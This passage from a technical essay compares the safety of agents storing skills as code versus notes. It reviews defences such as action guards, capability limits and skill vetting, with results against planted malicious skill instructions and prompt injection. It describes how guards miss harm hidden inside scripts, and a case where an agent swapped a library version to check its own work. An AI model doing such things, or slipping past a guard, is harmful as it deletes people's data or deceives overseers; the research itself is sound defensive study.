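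*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic difficulty, which is that an agent usually learns only whether a whole run succeeded or failed. It then has to guess which of its many actions mattered and under which conditions, and if it guesses wrong, it learns a misleading lesson.

To see how often this causes trouble, they collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 of these cases, and valid but applied outside its scope in 41. In another 45 the agent misused a valid item, and in 28 it overlooked a better one.

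The 41 cases are the closest to context drift, although they led to failed tasks rather than harmful actions. They make up about 12% of the 355 failures. The judge found no link to memory in 171 of the failures, since agents sometimes fail at a task they have solved before even when nothing has changed. A single model assigned all the causes, so the counts are estimates.

Lee and colleagues address this with WikiTrace, a system that gives the agent short lessons, each linked to its original record. They prompt the agent to open the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. With access to the records, the agent failed 4.5% of previously solved tasks, compared with 6.5% for an agent that had the same lessons but no records. Failures from wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13.

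This fits the finding that original records led to fewer unsafe actions than distilled notes, although Lee and colleagues measured task success, not safety. The link also helps only if the agent opens the record. A deletion is an easy task, and WikiTrace's agent opened the record in 22% of runs on easy tasks, compared with 44% on hard ones.

If the agent did open the record behind the deletion note, it would find the test workspace's path and the names of the 40 files, which should be enough to show that the contracts are a different case. It would not learn that the old files had been disposable unless somebody had said so at the time.

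## Checks at the time of use

An agent can open an old record or read a script before it acts, but it may skip both. Developers can build a check into the system that runs whatever the model does. A *use-time check* is a test of whether a stored item is acceptable in the run context, made just before or during its use.

The check can sit inside the skill, in the skill's permissions, at the point where the agent retrieves the skill, or between the agent's decision to act and the action. Its location determines what information it can use. Code inside `remove_old_exports` can examine every file, but only in ways its writer thought of. A reviewer of the agent's actions can see what the user asked for but may have little information about the files.

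### Preconditions stored with the skill

Fan and colleagues built their monitor for outdated skills, SkillGuard, around stored preconditions. It turns the text of a skill into a list of contracts, each with four parts:

c = (t, r, v, e)

Here t is the type of assumption, such as a package version or a web address. The role r is "operational" if the skill relies on the value and "incidental" if the value only appears in the text. The value to check is v, and e is the passage that serves as evidence for the contract.

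A pattern search first picks out possible assumptions, such as addresses, version numbers and configuration file names. A language model then assigns the roles and adds assumptions that no pattern would catch, such as the expected format of a reply. A typical skill yields 15 to 40 contracts. SkillGuard ignores the incidental ones and compares the rest with a list of known changes or with live sources, such as package registries.

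When the researchers supplied the list of changes, every alarm SkillGuard raised was correct (100% precision) with each of the five language models tested. SkillGuard found 76% of the real changes (its recall) with the best model and 24% to 62% with the other four. The simpler probes that ignore roles found only 30% of the changes and raised false alarms in 40% of unchanged cases. In a live test without a list, 22 of 49 real skills contained at least one outdated assumption. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly according to labels fixed in advance, and missed the other 10 outdated skills.

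The contracts also helped with repairs. A model told only that a skill was stale fixed it in 10% of cases, compared with 78% when it received the failed contract. But a plain description of the change led to repairs in 60% of cases and three rounds of self-correction in 80%, neither significantly different from 78%. So most of the gain may come from telling the model what changed, in whatever form. The method needs little computation. A language model makes one pass when a skill enters the library or needs a refresh, and later checks only compare text.

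SkillGuard detects outdated assumptions, though, which is a different task from detecting harm. For the guarded version of the deletion function, which works only in the test workspace, one contract might be:

(configuration, operational, `/work/test-17`, `SCRATCH = Path("/work/test-17")`)

If someone moves the workspace, this contract fails and SkillGuard should raise an alarm. If a colleague starts keeping the only copy of a dataset there, the path is still valid and SkillGuard raises no alarm. Fan and colleagues treat a trial run of the skill as the ideal detector, which finds every change but needs an environment where the skill can run. On the shared drive, a trial run of the deletion function would succeed and delete the contracts stored there.

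A precondition against harm has to cover the permissions, targets, stakes and purpose of the call. For the deletion routine it could look like this:

```python
def may_delete(path, task):
    return (
        path.parent == task.folder_to_clear
        and path.name in task.files_written_by_report_tool
        and path.owner() == "report-agent"
        and last_backup(path) > path.stat().st_mtime
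        and not on_legal_hold(path)
    )
```

`may_delete` would allow a deletion only if the current task names the folder as one to clear, the reporting tool wrote the file, and the file belongs to the agent's own account. There must also be a backup newer than the file's last change, and no order from the legal department to keep the file. The function that deletes files would call `may_delete` before each deletion and skip any file that fails. It would skip the signed contracts because a signing service wrote them, not the reporting tool.

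Only the file's name, folder, owner and date come from the file system. The rest would have to come from a record of the task, a log kept by the reporting tool, the backup system and a register of legal orders. Building and maintaining connections to these sources takes far more work than running the test, and an agent that has just cleared 40 worthless files has little reason to do it.

The check may not need to test all five conditions. In the earlier formula, a lasting loss requires that the account can delete the files, that somebody needs them and that no other copy exists, so a reliable test of any one of these is enough to prevent the loss. Testing for another copy is the most promising, because it doesn't require knowing what anybody needs. The routine could also keep a copy itself, by moving old files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. But a holding folder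 on the same drive frees no disk space, so the agent would have a reason to bypass it if the user wants more space.

Other systems also store conditions with skills. Li lists ContractSkill, which attaches conditions that must hold before and after a skill runs, and SkillOps, which gives skills typed contracts. As protection against harm, they all have the same limit as `may_delete`, because each check tests only what its writer included.

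### Permissions fixed at writing time

A skill that can't reach the shared drive can't delete anything there, even if nobody thought of the right precondition. To get this protection, the system could record which actions the agent was allowed to take when it saved the skill, and later run the skill with

A_run = A_write ∩ A_now

where A_write is the recorded set of actions, A_now is the set that the agent may take at present, and ∩ stands for what the two sets have in common. A new credential enlarges A_now but adds nothing to A_run. If an administrator withdraws a permission, it disappears from both. Under this rule, the mistaken call on `/mnt/shared/exports` would fail with a permission error, as it did under the old test account, but this time by design.

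Capabilities can enforce such limits inside a program. A *capability* in this sense is a value that code can't forge and that authorises a particular action on a particular resource, like the token that Hardy proposed for the compiler. Code without the value can't perform the action, so a new credential elsewhere in the process doesn't widen what a stored function can do, whereas it would with ambient authority.

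*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to code that a model writes while a program is running. A LACUNA program can contain a call such as `agent[Report]("summarise these files")`. When execution reaches the call, a model writes code for it, and the Scala compiler checks that code before any of it runs. The code may use only the names available at that point and must return a result of the stated type, here a Report. Code that fails the check does not run, and the model gets the compiler's error messages for another try.

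An optional and still experimental check also tracks capabilities. In one example, a program makes file access available within a block of code and prompts the model for a function that reads files. The compiler rejects the model's function because it would keep file access for later use outside the block. Code can't keep a capability beyond the block that granted it or gain one that the surrounding program doesn't supply.

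Skills in LACUNA are ordinary functions with fixed types for their inputs and results. A deletion skill could begin like this:

```scala
def removeOldExports(folder: ScratchFolder, days: Int): Unit
```

Suppose the skill requires a ScratchFolder, a capability to delete files in one disposable folder. An agent with the production credential then couldn't call the skill on the contracts unless somebody had issued a ScratchFolder for the drive they're on. Whoever issues the capability decides once whether a folder is disposable, instead of the agent deciding at every call. That person is more likely to know the answer, but they decide earlier, so if a colleague later puts contracts in a scratch folder, the skill will delete them.

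The body of a typed skill can also contain another `agent` call. The deletion skill could use fixed code to list the old files, ask a model which ones are disposable, and delete only those. This would restore a decision at the time of use that an ordinary script lacks. Zhao and colleagues caution that "well-typed is not correct," and here the compiler could guarantee that the model's code returns a list of files, but not that those files are disposable.

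The safeguards somewhat reduce performance. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, an agent using LACUNA solved 76.0%, compared with 90.0% for an agent that used the same model and called the same tools in the ordinary way. The paper describes the two as on par, but the difference is about 55 tasks. Models may also write Scala less well than more common languages.

In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read. Of 949 such attacks on each of two models, seven succeeded against one model and one against the other. Capabilities can't stop a misled agent from misusing access its task needs, so the protection depends on how narrowly the developer grants access.

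Generated code that holds no capability for the folder can still delete its files by starting an outside program, such as a shell that runs `find … -delete`. Scala has a safe mode that forbids this, but the developer has to switch it on.

The `allowed-tools` field in the Agent Skills format looks like a limit on permissions but works mainly in the other direction. The example in Agent Skills' specification is:

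```
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read
```

This entry approves git, jq and file reading in advance, but the field's definition doesn't forbid other tools. A skill that lists only `Read` could still lead the agent to run a deletion script if the user or the agent's general settings allow it. The entry lists tools, not accounts, so the same approval covers more when the account behind a command gains access to the production store. The software developer Willison (2025) called the specification "heavily under-specified" and quoted this field as an example.

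Binding permissions to a skill also blocks harmless reuse. The agent would have to ask for a new permission to clear 4,000 disposable exports from another test workspace. Permission limits also don't account for changes in stakes within the folders the agent may use. For example, switching off the backups raises the stakes but changes neither A_write nor A_now.

### Judging a skill again at retrieval

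Shao and colleagues found cases of unsafe tool reuse. An obvious response is to review a tool again each time an agent is about to use it, taking the new task into account. The reviewer would receive the code, its description, the user's request and any information the system has about the run context.

If the request is to make room on the shared drive, such a reviewer could require the agent to list the files before it runs `remove_old_exports`. But the agent hasn't chosen the arguments when the reviewer reads the script, so the reviewer can't know whether the call will target the contracts or a scratch folder on the same drive. Reading the script at every retrieval also uses tokens.

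It takes less work to judge each skill thoroughly once and consult the verdict at retrieval. *TRUSS* gives an example of a thorough first judgment. It inspects a skill's files against nine safety properties, such as staying within authorised data and tying important actions to valid authority. It then tries the skill in a sandbox, where a broker examines each action the agent requests before it takes effect. If a skill fails, the system revises it and restarts the checks.

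In a test on 84 pairs of skills, each with a clean version and a version containing a planted malicious instruction, the full procedure classified all 168 correctly. A language model judging the skills alone found 19% of the planted instructions, and inspecting the files without trial runs found 94%. Repairing skills was harder. On 155 attack cases with GPT-5.5, repairs only halved the share of successful attacks, from 38.7% to 19.4%.

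*TRUSS* ties each verdict to a digest, a short code computed from the contents of the skill's files. The verdict, like a user's approval of one exact version, stays in force even when someone issues a new credential or switches off the backups.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows skills from the task that produced them to later tasks. It separates three stages at which a system could prevent harm: authoring, when the agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill; retrieval, when a later task brings it up; and execution, when the agent follows it. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a Git hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically. The user wants the hook to send local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team address, and asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Much later, in a new session,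 a user asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent writes one that sends the settings file to that outside address.

The benchmark contains 525 tasks in 25 episodes. Each episode alternates malicious tasks with related harmless ones and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carries over from one task to the next, so any later change in behaviour must come from the library. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for learning skills, all with the same underlying model. The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. It retrieved one in the new session in 19, and the harm carried over in 15. One combination produced very general unsafe skills but never retrieved them, and it showed no harm in the new session.

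The SafeEvolve defence checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent reuses it. At writing, a language-model critic gives the skill a risk score and marks unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but may not add text. At retrieval, SafeEvolve ranks skills by their estimated usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, it counts the harm against every skill retrieved for that task, and it retires a skill once the evidence against it passes a threshold.

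The comparison below covers one agent, OpenClaw, and averages results over two learning methods. Both columns give the share of harmless tasks in the new session.

| Protection | Caused harm | Completed the requested work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, with usefulness signals only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of fixed security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
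| SafeEvolve-UP, a variant that protects useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's drop from 21.3% to 4.0% means harmful runs fell from 32 to six, while SecureClaw had seven. Surprisingly, harm still fell to 8.0% in the second row, which had the same controls but no information about safety, and the agent completed far more of its work. Much of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the library in better order.

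These skills were already unsafe when the agent wrote them (H(s, c0) was true in the earlier notation), so better judgment at that point could have caught the fault. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The results show that reviewing a library can limit the harm from bad skills, but they don't cover skills that were harmless at first.

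The deletion function would probably do well under SafeEvolve. The critic would find a short routine with a clean history, and every successful run would raise its estimated usefulness. The risk score used at retrieval comes from the earlier review, so it doesn't reflect what is on the shared drive today. The system would get its first evidence of danger from the run that deleted the contracts. Learning from harm this way works better for small, frequent mistakes than for irreversible losses.

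### Reviewing each proposed action

A guard can instead wait until the agent has chosen an action and its arguments. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how harmless notes affect agents, also tested such a guard. It is a separate call to a language model, which decides

G(x, τ, a) → {Allow, Block}

where x is the user's request, τ is the record of up to 20 previous steps, and a is the proposed action with all its arguments. The guard also receives the tool's declared format and short notes on its effects. It doesn't receive the retrieved notes or the agent's reasoning. If it blocks an action, the run ends, and an error or timeout in the guard counts as a block.

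The table shows results, in percent, for agents that used notes. The accuracy figures come from harmless requests and the unsafe action rates from harmful ones.

| Benchmark | Unsafe action rate, no guard | Unsafe action rate, guard | Accuracy, no guard | Accuracy, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 86.7 | 44.0 | 70.3 | 67.6 |
| AgentHarm | 30.7 | 6.9 | 79.0 | 71.9 |
| LPS-Bench | 66.2 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 52.3 |

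With the guard, the unsafe action rate fell by 23.8 to 46.2 points, a larger change than adding the notes had caused. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on average but stayed higher than for agents with neither the guard nor notes. The figures without the guard match those for Qwen3-30B, so the experiment probably covers only that model. The guard adds a model call for every proposed action.

Agents still did something unsafe in 44% of runs on the household tasks. On LPS-Bench, the share of harmful requests that the agent completed fell from 55.4% to 3.1%, but the unsafe action rate was still 20%. This means that in roughly one run in six, the agent did something unsafe without finishing the harmful task, perhaps because the guard blocked only a later action, which would be too late to prevent a deletion.

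How much the guard can learn about a deletion depends on the carrier. Suppose the agent is preparing the March report from its note and proposes these two actions in turn:

```
ls -l /mnt/shared/exports
find /mnt/shared/exports -type f -mtime +30 -delete
```

When the guard reviews the second command, the user's request and the names of the contracts are both available to it. The command itself contains the rule for what to delete. With the code skill, the agent may propose only this:

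```
python scripts/remove_old_exports.py --folder /mnt/shared/exports --days 30
```

In the formula, a is now the name of a script and two arguments, and doesn't include the script's body, which contains the rule. If the agent never listed the folder, τ contains no file names either. Once the guard allows the call, the script deletes 300 files with no further proposals for the guard to check. The guard has even less information when the deletion is nested inside `close_month`, and it receives no proposal when an ordinary timer starts the script.

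A note doesn't ensure a careful review. If the agent skips the listing, the guard doesn't see the file names in either case, and the single `find` command also deletes 300 files at once. But the guard can at least read the rule in the `find` command.

An accurate effect note, such as "permanently deletes every file older than the given age", would reduce some of the script's disadvantage. But an agent that wrote the script for itself would probably also write the note, in the same test workspace and with the same assumptions. The guard could also read the script's source. Better still, the script could have a preview mode that lists the files it would delete, so that the guard reviews 300 contract names before any file is deleted.

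Developers could also place the guard below the script, where it would check every deletion, including those made by nested calls and scheduled runs. At one second per check, 300 files would take five minutes and 40,000 would take about 11 hours. A fixed test such as `may_delete` is fast enough to use here, but a language model would have to review files in batches.

The experiment doesn't show how well a guard handles innocent requests, because it measured unsafe action rates only on harmful ones. With the March report, x contains no sign of danger, so the guard would have to detect it from the command and the file names. It might do this better than the agent, since it has no note listing the deletion of old exports as part of the job, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that case.

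### The time between the check and the deletion

Even a correct answer can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the guard approves the deletion call because a preview lists only disposable exports. The script starts four seconds later and reads the folder again. If a colleague restores an archive of old contracts to the folder during those four seconds, the files keep their original dates, so the script deletes them.

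The agent can close most of this gap by giving the script the exact list of files that the guard reviewed, with their sizes and dates. The script then deletes only the listed files whose sizes and dates haven't changed. Lilienthal and Hong's fused tools shorten such a gap by removing the model's turn between the check and the use, but here the guard reviews the files during that turn.

Even a test inside the loop leaves a gap between the check and the deletion. `may_delete` checks the file at a path, and the next line deletes whatever file is at that path by then. To avoid this, the routine could move each file to a folder that no other program can use, test it there, and then delete it or put it back. Within one file system the move is a single operation, and after it no other program can swap the file by name. Opening the file once and keeping it open, the usual fix for the classic file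 race, doesn't help here because standard Unix systems delete files by name. The routine doesn't need to protect permission checks this way, because the operating system checks permissions as part of the deletion.

A check can also rely on information that is already out of date. `on_legal_hold` reads a register that the legal department maintains by hand. If a court order arrives at nine and the department enters it at eleven, a check at ten finds no order, and the script deletes evidence. Running the check closer to the deletion wouldn't change the result. The holding folder would save the files, because it gives the legal department 30 days to ask for them back.

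## Which fails worse, code or notes

Running `remove_old_exports` on the folder with the signed contracts always does harm, while an agent working from the deletion note might not do any. Code therefore fails more often in this case, but a rarer failure can do more harm if nobody notices it or if it happens again on every run.

### Five points of comparison

Drift causes harm more often with code than with notes. A model that rereads notes has a chance to notice a problem, although the experiments suggest that models often miss it. Notes can also cause harm when nothing has changed. Even in the original test workspace, a model might decide that "old exports" includes the data files for this month's report, whereas the same function call on the same files always deletes the same ones.

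Whether failures are easier to see in code or in notes depends on what the drift does. When drift breaks a routine, code usually returns an error, but a model following notes may work around the problem and hide it. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used a skill while adding a module to the spreadsheet library openpyxl. The agent found the project's old version incompatible, installed a newer one and checked its work against that. The module then failed the task's tests, which used the project's own copy.

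When drift silently causes harm, notes leave better evidence than code. With notes, the agent's record contains the full `find` command and perhaps a list of file names, so someone who notices that a contract is missing can work out what happened. With a code skill, the record may contain only the script's name and two arguments.

Code repeats mistakes more consistently than notes do, since a function makes the same error on every run and for every agent that shares the library. This spreads the damage but makes the fault easy to reproduce. With a note, a model may misread it once and then read it correctly when a developer investigates. Notes can repeat mistakes too, because the same model with the same note in a similar folder will often make the same choice.

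Notes and code each have an advantage when inspected before use. Jiang and colleagues' review of agent skills describes natural-language skills as easy to write and audit, but ambiguous and impossible to verify with traditional tests, and code as testable but brittle when its surroundings change. Someone in the legal department could object to "delete those over 30 days old" without knowing any Python, but nobody can tell from that sentence what a model will do with it next year. A trial run of the function on a copy of the folder predicts the real run almost perfectly. Many notes are also much longer than one sentence, and *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the text in skill bodies is not actionable, so a reviewer has to search for the sentences that matter.

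A note is quicker to fix than code, but the fix is less certain to work. Anyone can add "only in /work/test-17" to the note, and the next model will probably comply, but no test can confirm that every later model will. A guard in the function takes more work to add, but it applies to every call, including those from `close_month`. Finding the cause may be harder than either fix. Dong and colleagues built a tool that compares a failed run with a better run of the same task, and its diagnosis matched their own in 111 of 125 failed tasks. The tool needs that better run, though, and a company whose contracts have just disappeared may not have one.

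### Where each carrier does best

Code works best for narrow routines whose conditions a program can test. Suppose the deletion function refuses any folder outside the test workspace, moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and has tests for both behaviours. A developer can check these behaviours once, and they stay the same until someone edits the code, even if the company switches models. A new model could interpret every note in the store differently.

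Notes work best when the facts that matter are easy to see at run time but hard to list in advance. For example, a model working from notes that finds 300 contracts in a folder called exports can ask whether anyone needs them. A better model may also interpret old notes better, without anyone revising them. A better model helps with a stored function only if it examines the script or the folder before the call.

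### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how these considerations combine. All the numbers in it are invented and say nothing about how often real agents fail. Let

- q be the share of reuses in a changed context, where the stored routine would do harm if it ran as written
- n be the share of those in which a model rereading the note notices the problem and avoids the harm
- m be the rate of harmful misreadings in unchanged contexts
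- g_c and g_n be the shares of harm that use-time checks stop, for code and for notes

The expected harm per reuse is then:

Code: q(1 − g_c)

Notes: (1 − g_n)[q(1 − n) + (1 − q)m]

In 100 reuses with q = 0.1, n = 0.7 and m = 2/90, ten fall in changed contexts, and without checks the code skill does harm in all ten. The model with the note misses the problem in three of those ten and misreads the note in two of the other 90, so it does harm five times. The table adds different checks to this example.

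| Share of harm that checks stop | Harmful runs with code | Harmful runs with notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| 90% for code, 50% for notes | 1 | 2.5 |
| 90% for both | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% for code, 90% for notes | 5 | 0.5 |

The order reverses in the second row because the checks on code miss only 10% of harm, while the checks on notes miss 50%. With equally good checks, notes would lead to half as many harmful runs as code, so code does better only if its checks miss less than half the share of harm that the checks on notes miss.

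Whether real checks favour code depends on where developers put them. A test inside the function runs on every call, while a model working from a note can write a command that bypasses the test. But someone reviewing proposed actions learns more from a `find` command than from a script's name, so that check could produce the result in the last row instead.

The order also depends on how often contexts change. Without checks, notes do harm more often than code whenever q is below m/(n + m), which is about 3% here. If q is 0.01, code does harm once in 100 reuses and notes do harm 2.5 times, mostly because agents misread them when nothing has changed. An agent that clears the same workspace every night probably has a q this low, while an agent with a large shared library may have a much higher one. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of skills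 available for a task from 5 to 100. Of the skills agents used, the share intended for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Task success stayed fairly stable, so many of the other skills may have been harmless or even useful, but the agents were using them outside the tasks they were meant for.

At q = 0.1, notes do better than unchecked code as long as the model reading them notices more than one change in five. The experiments on benign notes don't give a usable value for n, because they mostly measured responses to harmful requests. The calculation also assumes that an agent never notices the problem before calling the script. If it sometimes does, g_c can include those cases.

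### Equal counts, unequal losses

The formulas count harmful runs, but some harmful runs do far more damage than others. In the second row of the table, suppose that the one failure with code deletes 300 contracts and each failure with a note deletes ten. Code then loses 300 files and notes lose 25, although code fails less often. A failure with a note can also be the more damaging one, for instance if the model writes a `find` command that clears the subfolders too. The size of a loss is easier to predict with code, but it isn't always smaller.

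The comparison also depends on whether the runs repeat on the same archive. Suppose the ten changed contexts are ten different archives. Without checks, the function damages all ten, while a model that notices seven times out of ten damages about three. Now suppose they are ten monthly runs on the same archive. The function deletes the contracts in the first month. If the model has a 70% chance of noticing them each month, independently of earlier months, its chance of noticing every time is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The contracts are therefore about 97% likely to be gone by the end, so the note mainly delays the loss. The delay is useful only if the agent tells someone about the contracts when it notices them.

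If the model instead reads the note the same way every month, the chance of losing the archive stays at 30%. If it did lose the archive, it would delete the files in the first month, as the function does.

### Programs and text on the same websites

Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for stored skills. Several studies have compared ways of storing skills by how many ordinary tasks agents complete. The closest, *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), compares ASI, a browsing agent that stores Python functions, with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores text. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

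ASI tests its functions before it keeps them:

1. A model judges whether the agent completed a task. Only successful attempts continue.
2. A model writes functions for parts of the attempt, such as `search_product`, and rewrites the attempt to call them.
3. The system removes any basic actions after the last call to a function. Otherwise, the rewritten attempt could end by sending the user the correct answer from the original run, even if the new functions didn't work.
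4. The agent repeats the task, starting with the rewritten attempt and completing the rest itself.
5. A function enters the library if the model judges the task solved, the run used at least one new function, and every call to one changed the web page.

`remove_old_exports` would do well on an equivalent test for files, because the report still runs, the agent has called the function, and the folder has changed. A cautious version that only listed the old files might fail the requirement that the folder change. The repeat run, like the first, takes place in the context where the function was written.

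On WebArena's 812 tasks, the agent with programs completed 40.4%, the agent with text skills 36.3% and an agent without skills 32.7%. The paper's figure of 11.3% for the lead over text is relative. The absolute difference is about four percentage points, or 33 tasks.

A further experiment on the shopping site separated the effect of storing skills as code or text from the effect of testing them. In its third condition, a model rewrote the tested programs as text.

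| Stored item | How the agent used it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Read it in the prompt | 32.6% |
| Tested programs | Read them in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Tested programs, rewritten as text | Read them in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested programs | Called them | 40.1% |

So tested text came within 1.1 points of callable programs, and most of the advantage came from testing. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because the main results give the text agent 34.8% on this site, and 32.6% is the score of the agent without skills. But even starting from 34.8%, the tested text accounts for 4.2 of the 5.3 points gained.

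Programs also let the agent finish in fewer steps. To change a billing and a shipping address, ASI needed 4 steps and the text agent needed 27. Fewer steps save time and money but give the model fewer chances to detect that something is wrong.

### When the skills moved to other sites

Wang and colleagues then tried the skills on real websites, using Target instead of the simulated shop, Reddit instead of the simulated forum, and Google Maps instead of OpenStreetMap. The agent with programs completed 90.0% of the shopping tasks and 76.7% of the forum tasks, compared with 80.0% and 56.7% for the text agent. On Google Maps, the text agent did better, completing 100% of the tasks compared with 93.3%. Each site had only ten queries, so one query changes the score for a single run by ten percentage points.

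The function `search_product` worked on Target, but `sort_by_listings` didn't, because it picked an option from a drop-down menu and Target uses a sidebar for sorting. The agents often recognised when a function was incompatible and rarely tried to use it. That is encouraging, but an incompatible menu makes the function fail rather than do harm.

The tests couldn't have revealed harmful drift because they left out the situations in which a working function does harm. Wang and colleagues chose queries that only looked up information and excluded anything that risked privacy or had an irreversible effect, such as a purchase or a changed password. They also excluded administrative and software-development sites, where the safety concerns were more severe. These precautions were sensible for tests on live websites.

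### A newer result in favour of text

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) found that text skills did better than code skills. The study tested 11 models on office work, data science and tasks that span several apps, with the same prompt for writing both kinds of skill. The agents wrote either one skill for each whole task or one for each subtask. The table shows average task success in percent.

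| One skill for each | No skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtask | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Text beat code by 2.9 points for whole tasks and 1.4 for subtasks. Skills drawn from whole tasks made agents worse on average, sometimes by a lot. On the app tasks, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27.3% without skills to 17.0% with text and 1.0% with code.

Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model tested, was a partial exception. With code skills for subtasks, it completed 77.5% of the app tasks, compared with 72.4% with text. It also did slightly better with code on office work and slightly worse on data science. The confidence intervals overlap in all three cases, so this is only a hint that stronger models can make better use of code.

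Testing may explain why the two studies disagree. ASI kept a function only after a successful repeat run. In Feng and colleagues' study, agents wrote skills after both solved and unsolved tasks, and the system discarded code that failed to load. It lacked the repeat-run test, which contributed most to ASI's advantage on the shopping site. The studies also used different models, tasks and retrieval methods, so testing is only one possible explanation.

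In Feng et al., the agents could read every retrieved function in the prompt before calling it. In the Agent Skills format, an agent can call a script without reading it, so the result does not directly measure what happens when the model sees only a script's name and description.

### Which notes transfer

Notes also differ from one another. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories from other kinds of programming tasks, in four formats. A trajectory lists earlier commands and their output, a workflow keeps the reusable actions, a summary describes what happened and why, and an insight gives general advice. All four count as notes here, even the trajectories.

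With GPT-5-mini, the agent solved an average of 52.3% of tasks across six benchmarks without memories, where a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Adding memories raised the average to 53.4% for trajectories, 53.8% for workflows, 54.6% for summaries and 56.0% for insights. More abstract memories did better, though the differences are small. Kim and colleagues also compared insights with one another and found that those revealing less about their original task did about one point better.

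In one failed run, the agent followed a stored trajectory too literally and got an error because the trajectory's commands didn't suit the new task. In another, it applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ task. Both failures resemble those of code skills. In a third kind of failure, specific to notes, the agent used an insight that recommended rigorous validation to justify a shortcut. So abstract advice can avoid the problem of outdated commands and still be misinterpreted.

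The format that transfers best may not be the safest. The prompt for insights told the model not to mention specific files or details, so an insight written from the first deletion would omit the test workspace and the 40 file names. In the tests with benign notes, original records were safer than distilled procedures, but the steps in the procedures seemed to cause most of the added risk, and an insight may contain no steps. Kim and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues measured only task success, so the safety of insights remains untested.

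### When a note starts a script

Developers don't have to choose one carrier. A skill folder can contain a note that determines when a script runs:

```
When disk space is low, run scripts/remove_old_exports.py
on the exports folder with --days 30.
```

A mixed skill can combine the weaknesses of notes and code, even though it seems sensible to have the model judge the situation and the script do the repetitive part. If the model takes "the exports folder" to mean the one with the contracts, the script runs to completion on the wrong folder without the model making another decision. In the invented model above, an unguarded mixed skill does harm five times in 100 reuses, the same as the note alone, but each failure can do as much damage as the script can. Five may be too low, because the model is less likely to notice a problem when it can't see the deletion rule.

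If the script also contains a guard that stops 90% of harmful runs, and the model and the guard miss problems independently, harm falls to 0.5 runs in 100, which is better than the guarded function alone. But their misses may not be independent, because the same agent may have written the note and the guard in the same test workspace, assuming that anything called an export is disposable. In the worst case, the model misses every problem that the guard misses, so one harmful run in a changed context gets past both. Two misreadings in unchanged contexts add an average of 0.2 after the guard, for a total of 1.2, which is slightly worse than the guarded function without a note.

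Mixed skills also need more maintenance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) considers the coordination burden highest for this type, because the documents, the code and the links between them all have to stay consistent. If someone repairs the skill by adding "test workspace only" to the note, the script still accepts any folder, and a timer that starts it directly runs the script without the note. Jiang and colleagues' review warns that when instructions and code conflict, the agent has to decide which to follow, but an agent that hasn't read the script won't know there is a conflict.

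Each part may also pass inspection on its own, because the sentence about disk space is reasonable and the script does what its name describes. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes a similar point about separate skills, whose harmless functions can combine to create a risk that can't be seen in either skill alone. A reviewer of a mixed skill should therefore test the note and the script together, on the kind of folder where an agent might use them.

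### The missing safety experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared the safety of storing the same experience as code and as notes. Zhang and colleagues tested benign skills only as text instructions, and the study of reused tools covered code without matching notes. According to *Agent Skill Evolution*, existing studies of skills either compare having a skill with not having it or analyse a single version of it.

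In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong and colleagues ran the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 under different skills, or with no skill, and attributed 307 problems to a skill. In 125 cases the task failed, and in 182 it succeeded at a much higher cost. They categorized the problems by what went wrong, such as a file in the wrong place or excessive testing, without separating scripts from instructions. They also didn't measure safety, so their results don't show whether code or notes fail worse. Only two of the 125 failed tasks involved a skill that didn't apply to the task, so a safety test should use skills that appear to fit.

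The missing experiment could start with one record of an agent clearing 40 disposable files, which researchers would turn into a note, a function and a mixed skill. Jiang, Huang and colleagues show how to keep the experience constant: they distilled the same sets of successful and failed runs into either a workflow memory or a SKILL.md file, then tested both on the same tasks. Skills did 6.06 points better, but that figure measures task success, and they did not test a purely code form.

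All three versions would need to contain the same information. If the note named the test workspace but the function accepted any folder without a warning, the experiment would measure the effect of the missing condition as well as the effect of the format. A second set of versions could all leave the condition out, as agents often do in practice. Some agents should also receive the function's full text, and others only its name and description, to separate the effect of code from the effect of not reading it.

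A fourth group of agents should have no stored item. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) reports that agents sometimes complete tasks unsafely even without a skill, at rates that vary by model. Without the fourth group, researchers might blame a note for a deletion that the model would have made anyway.

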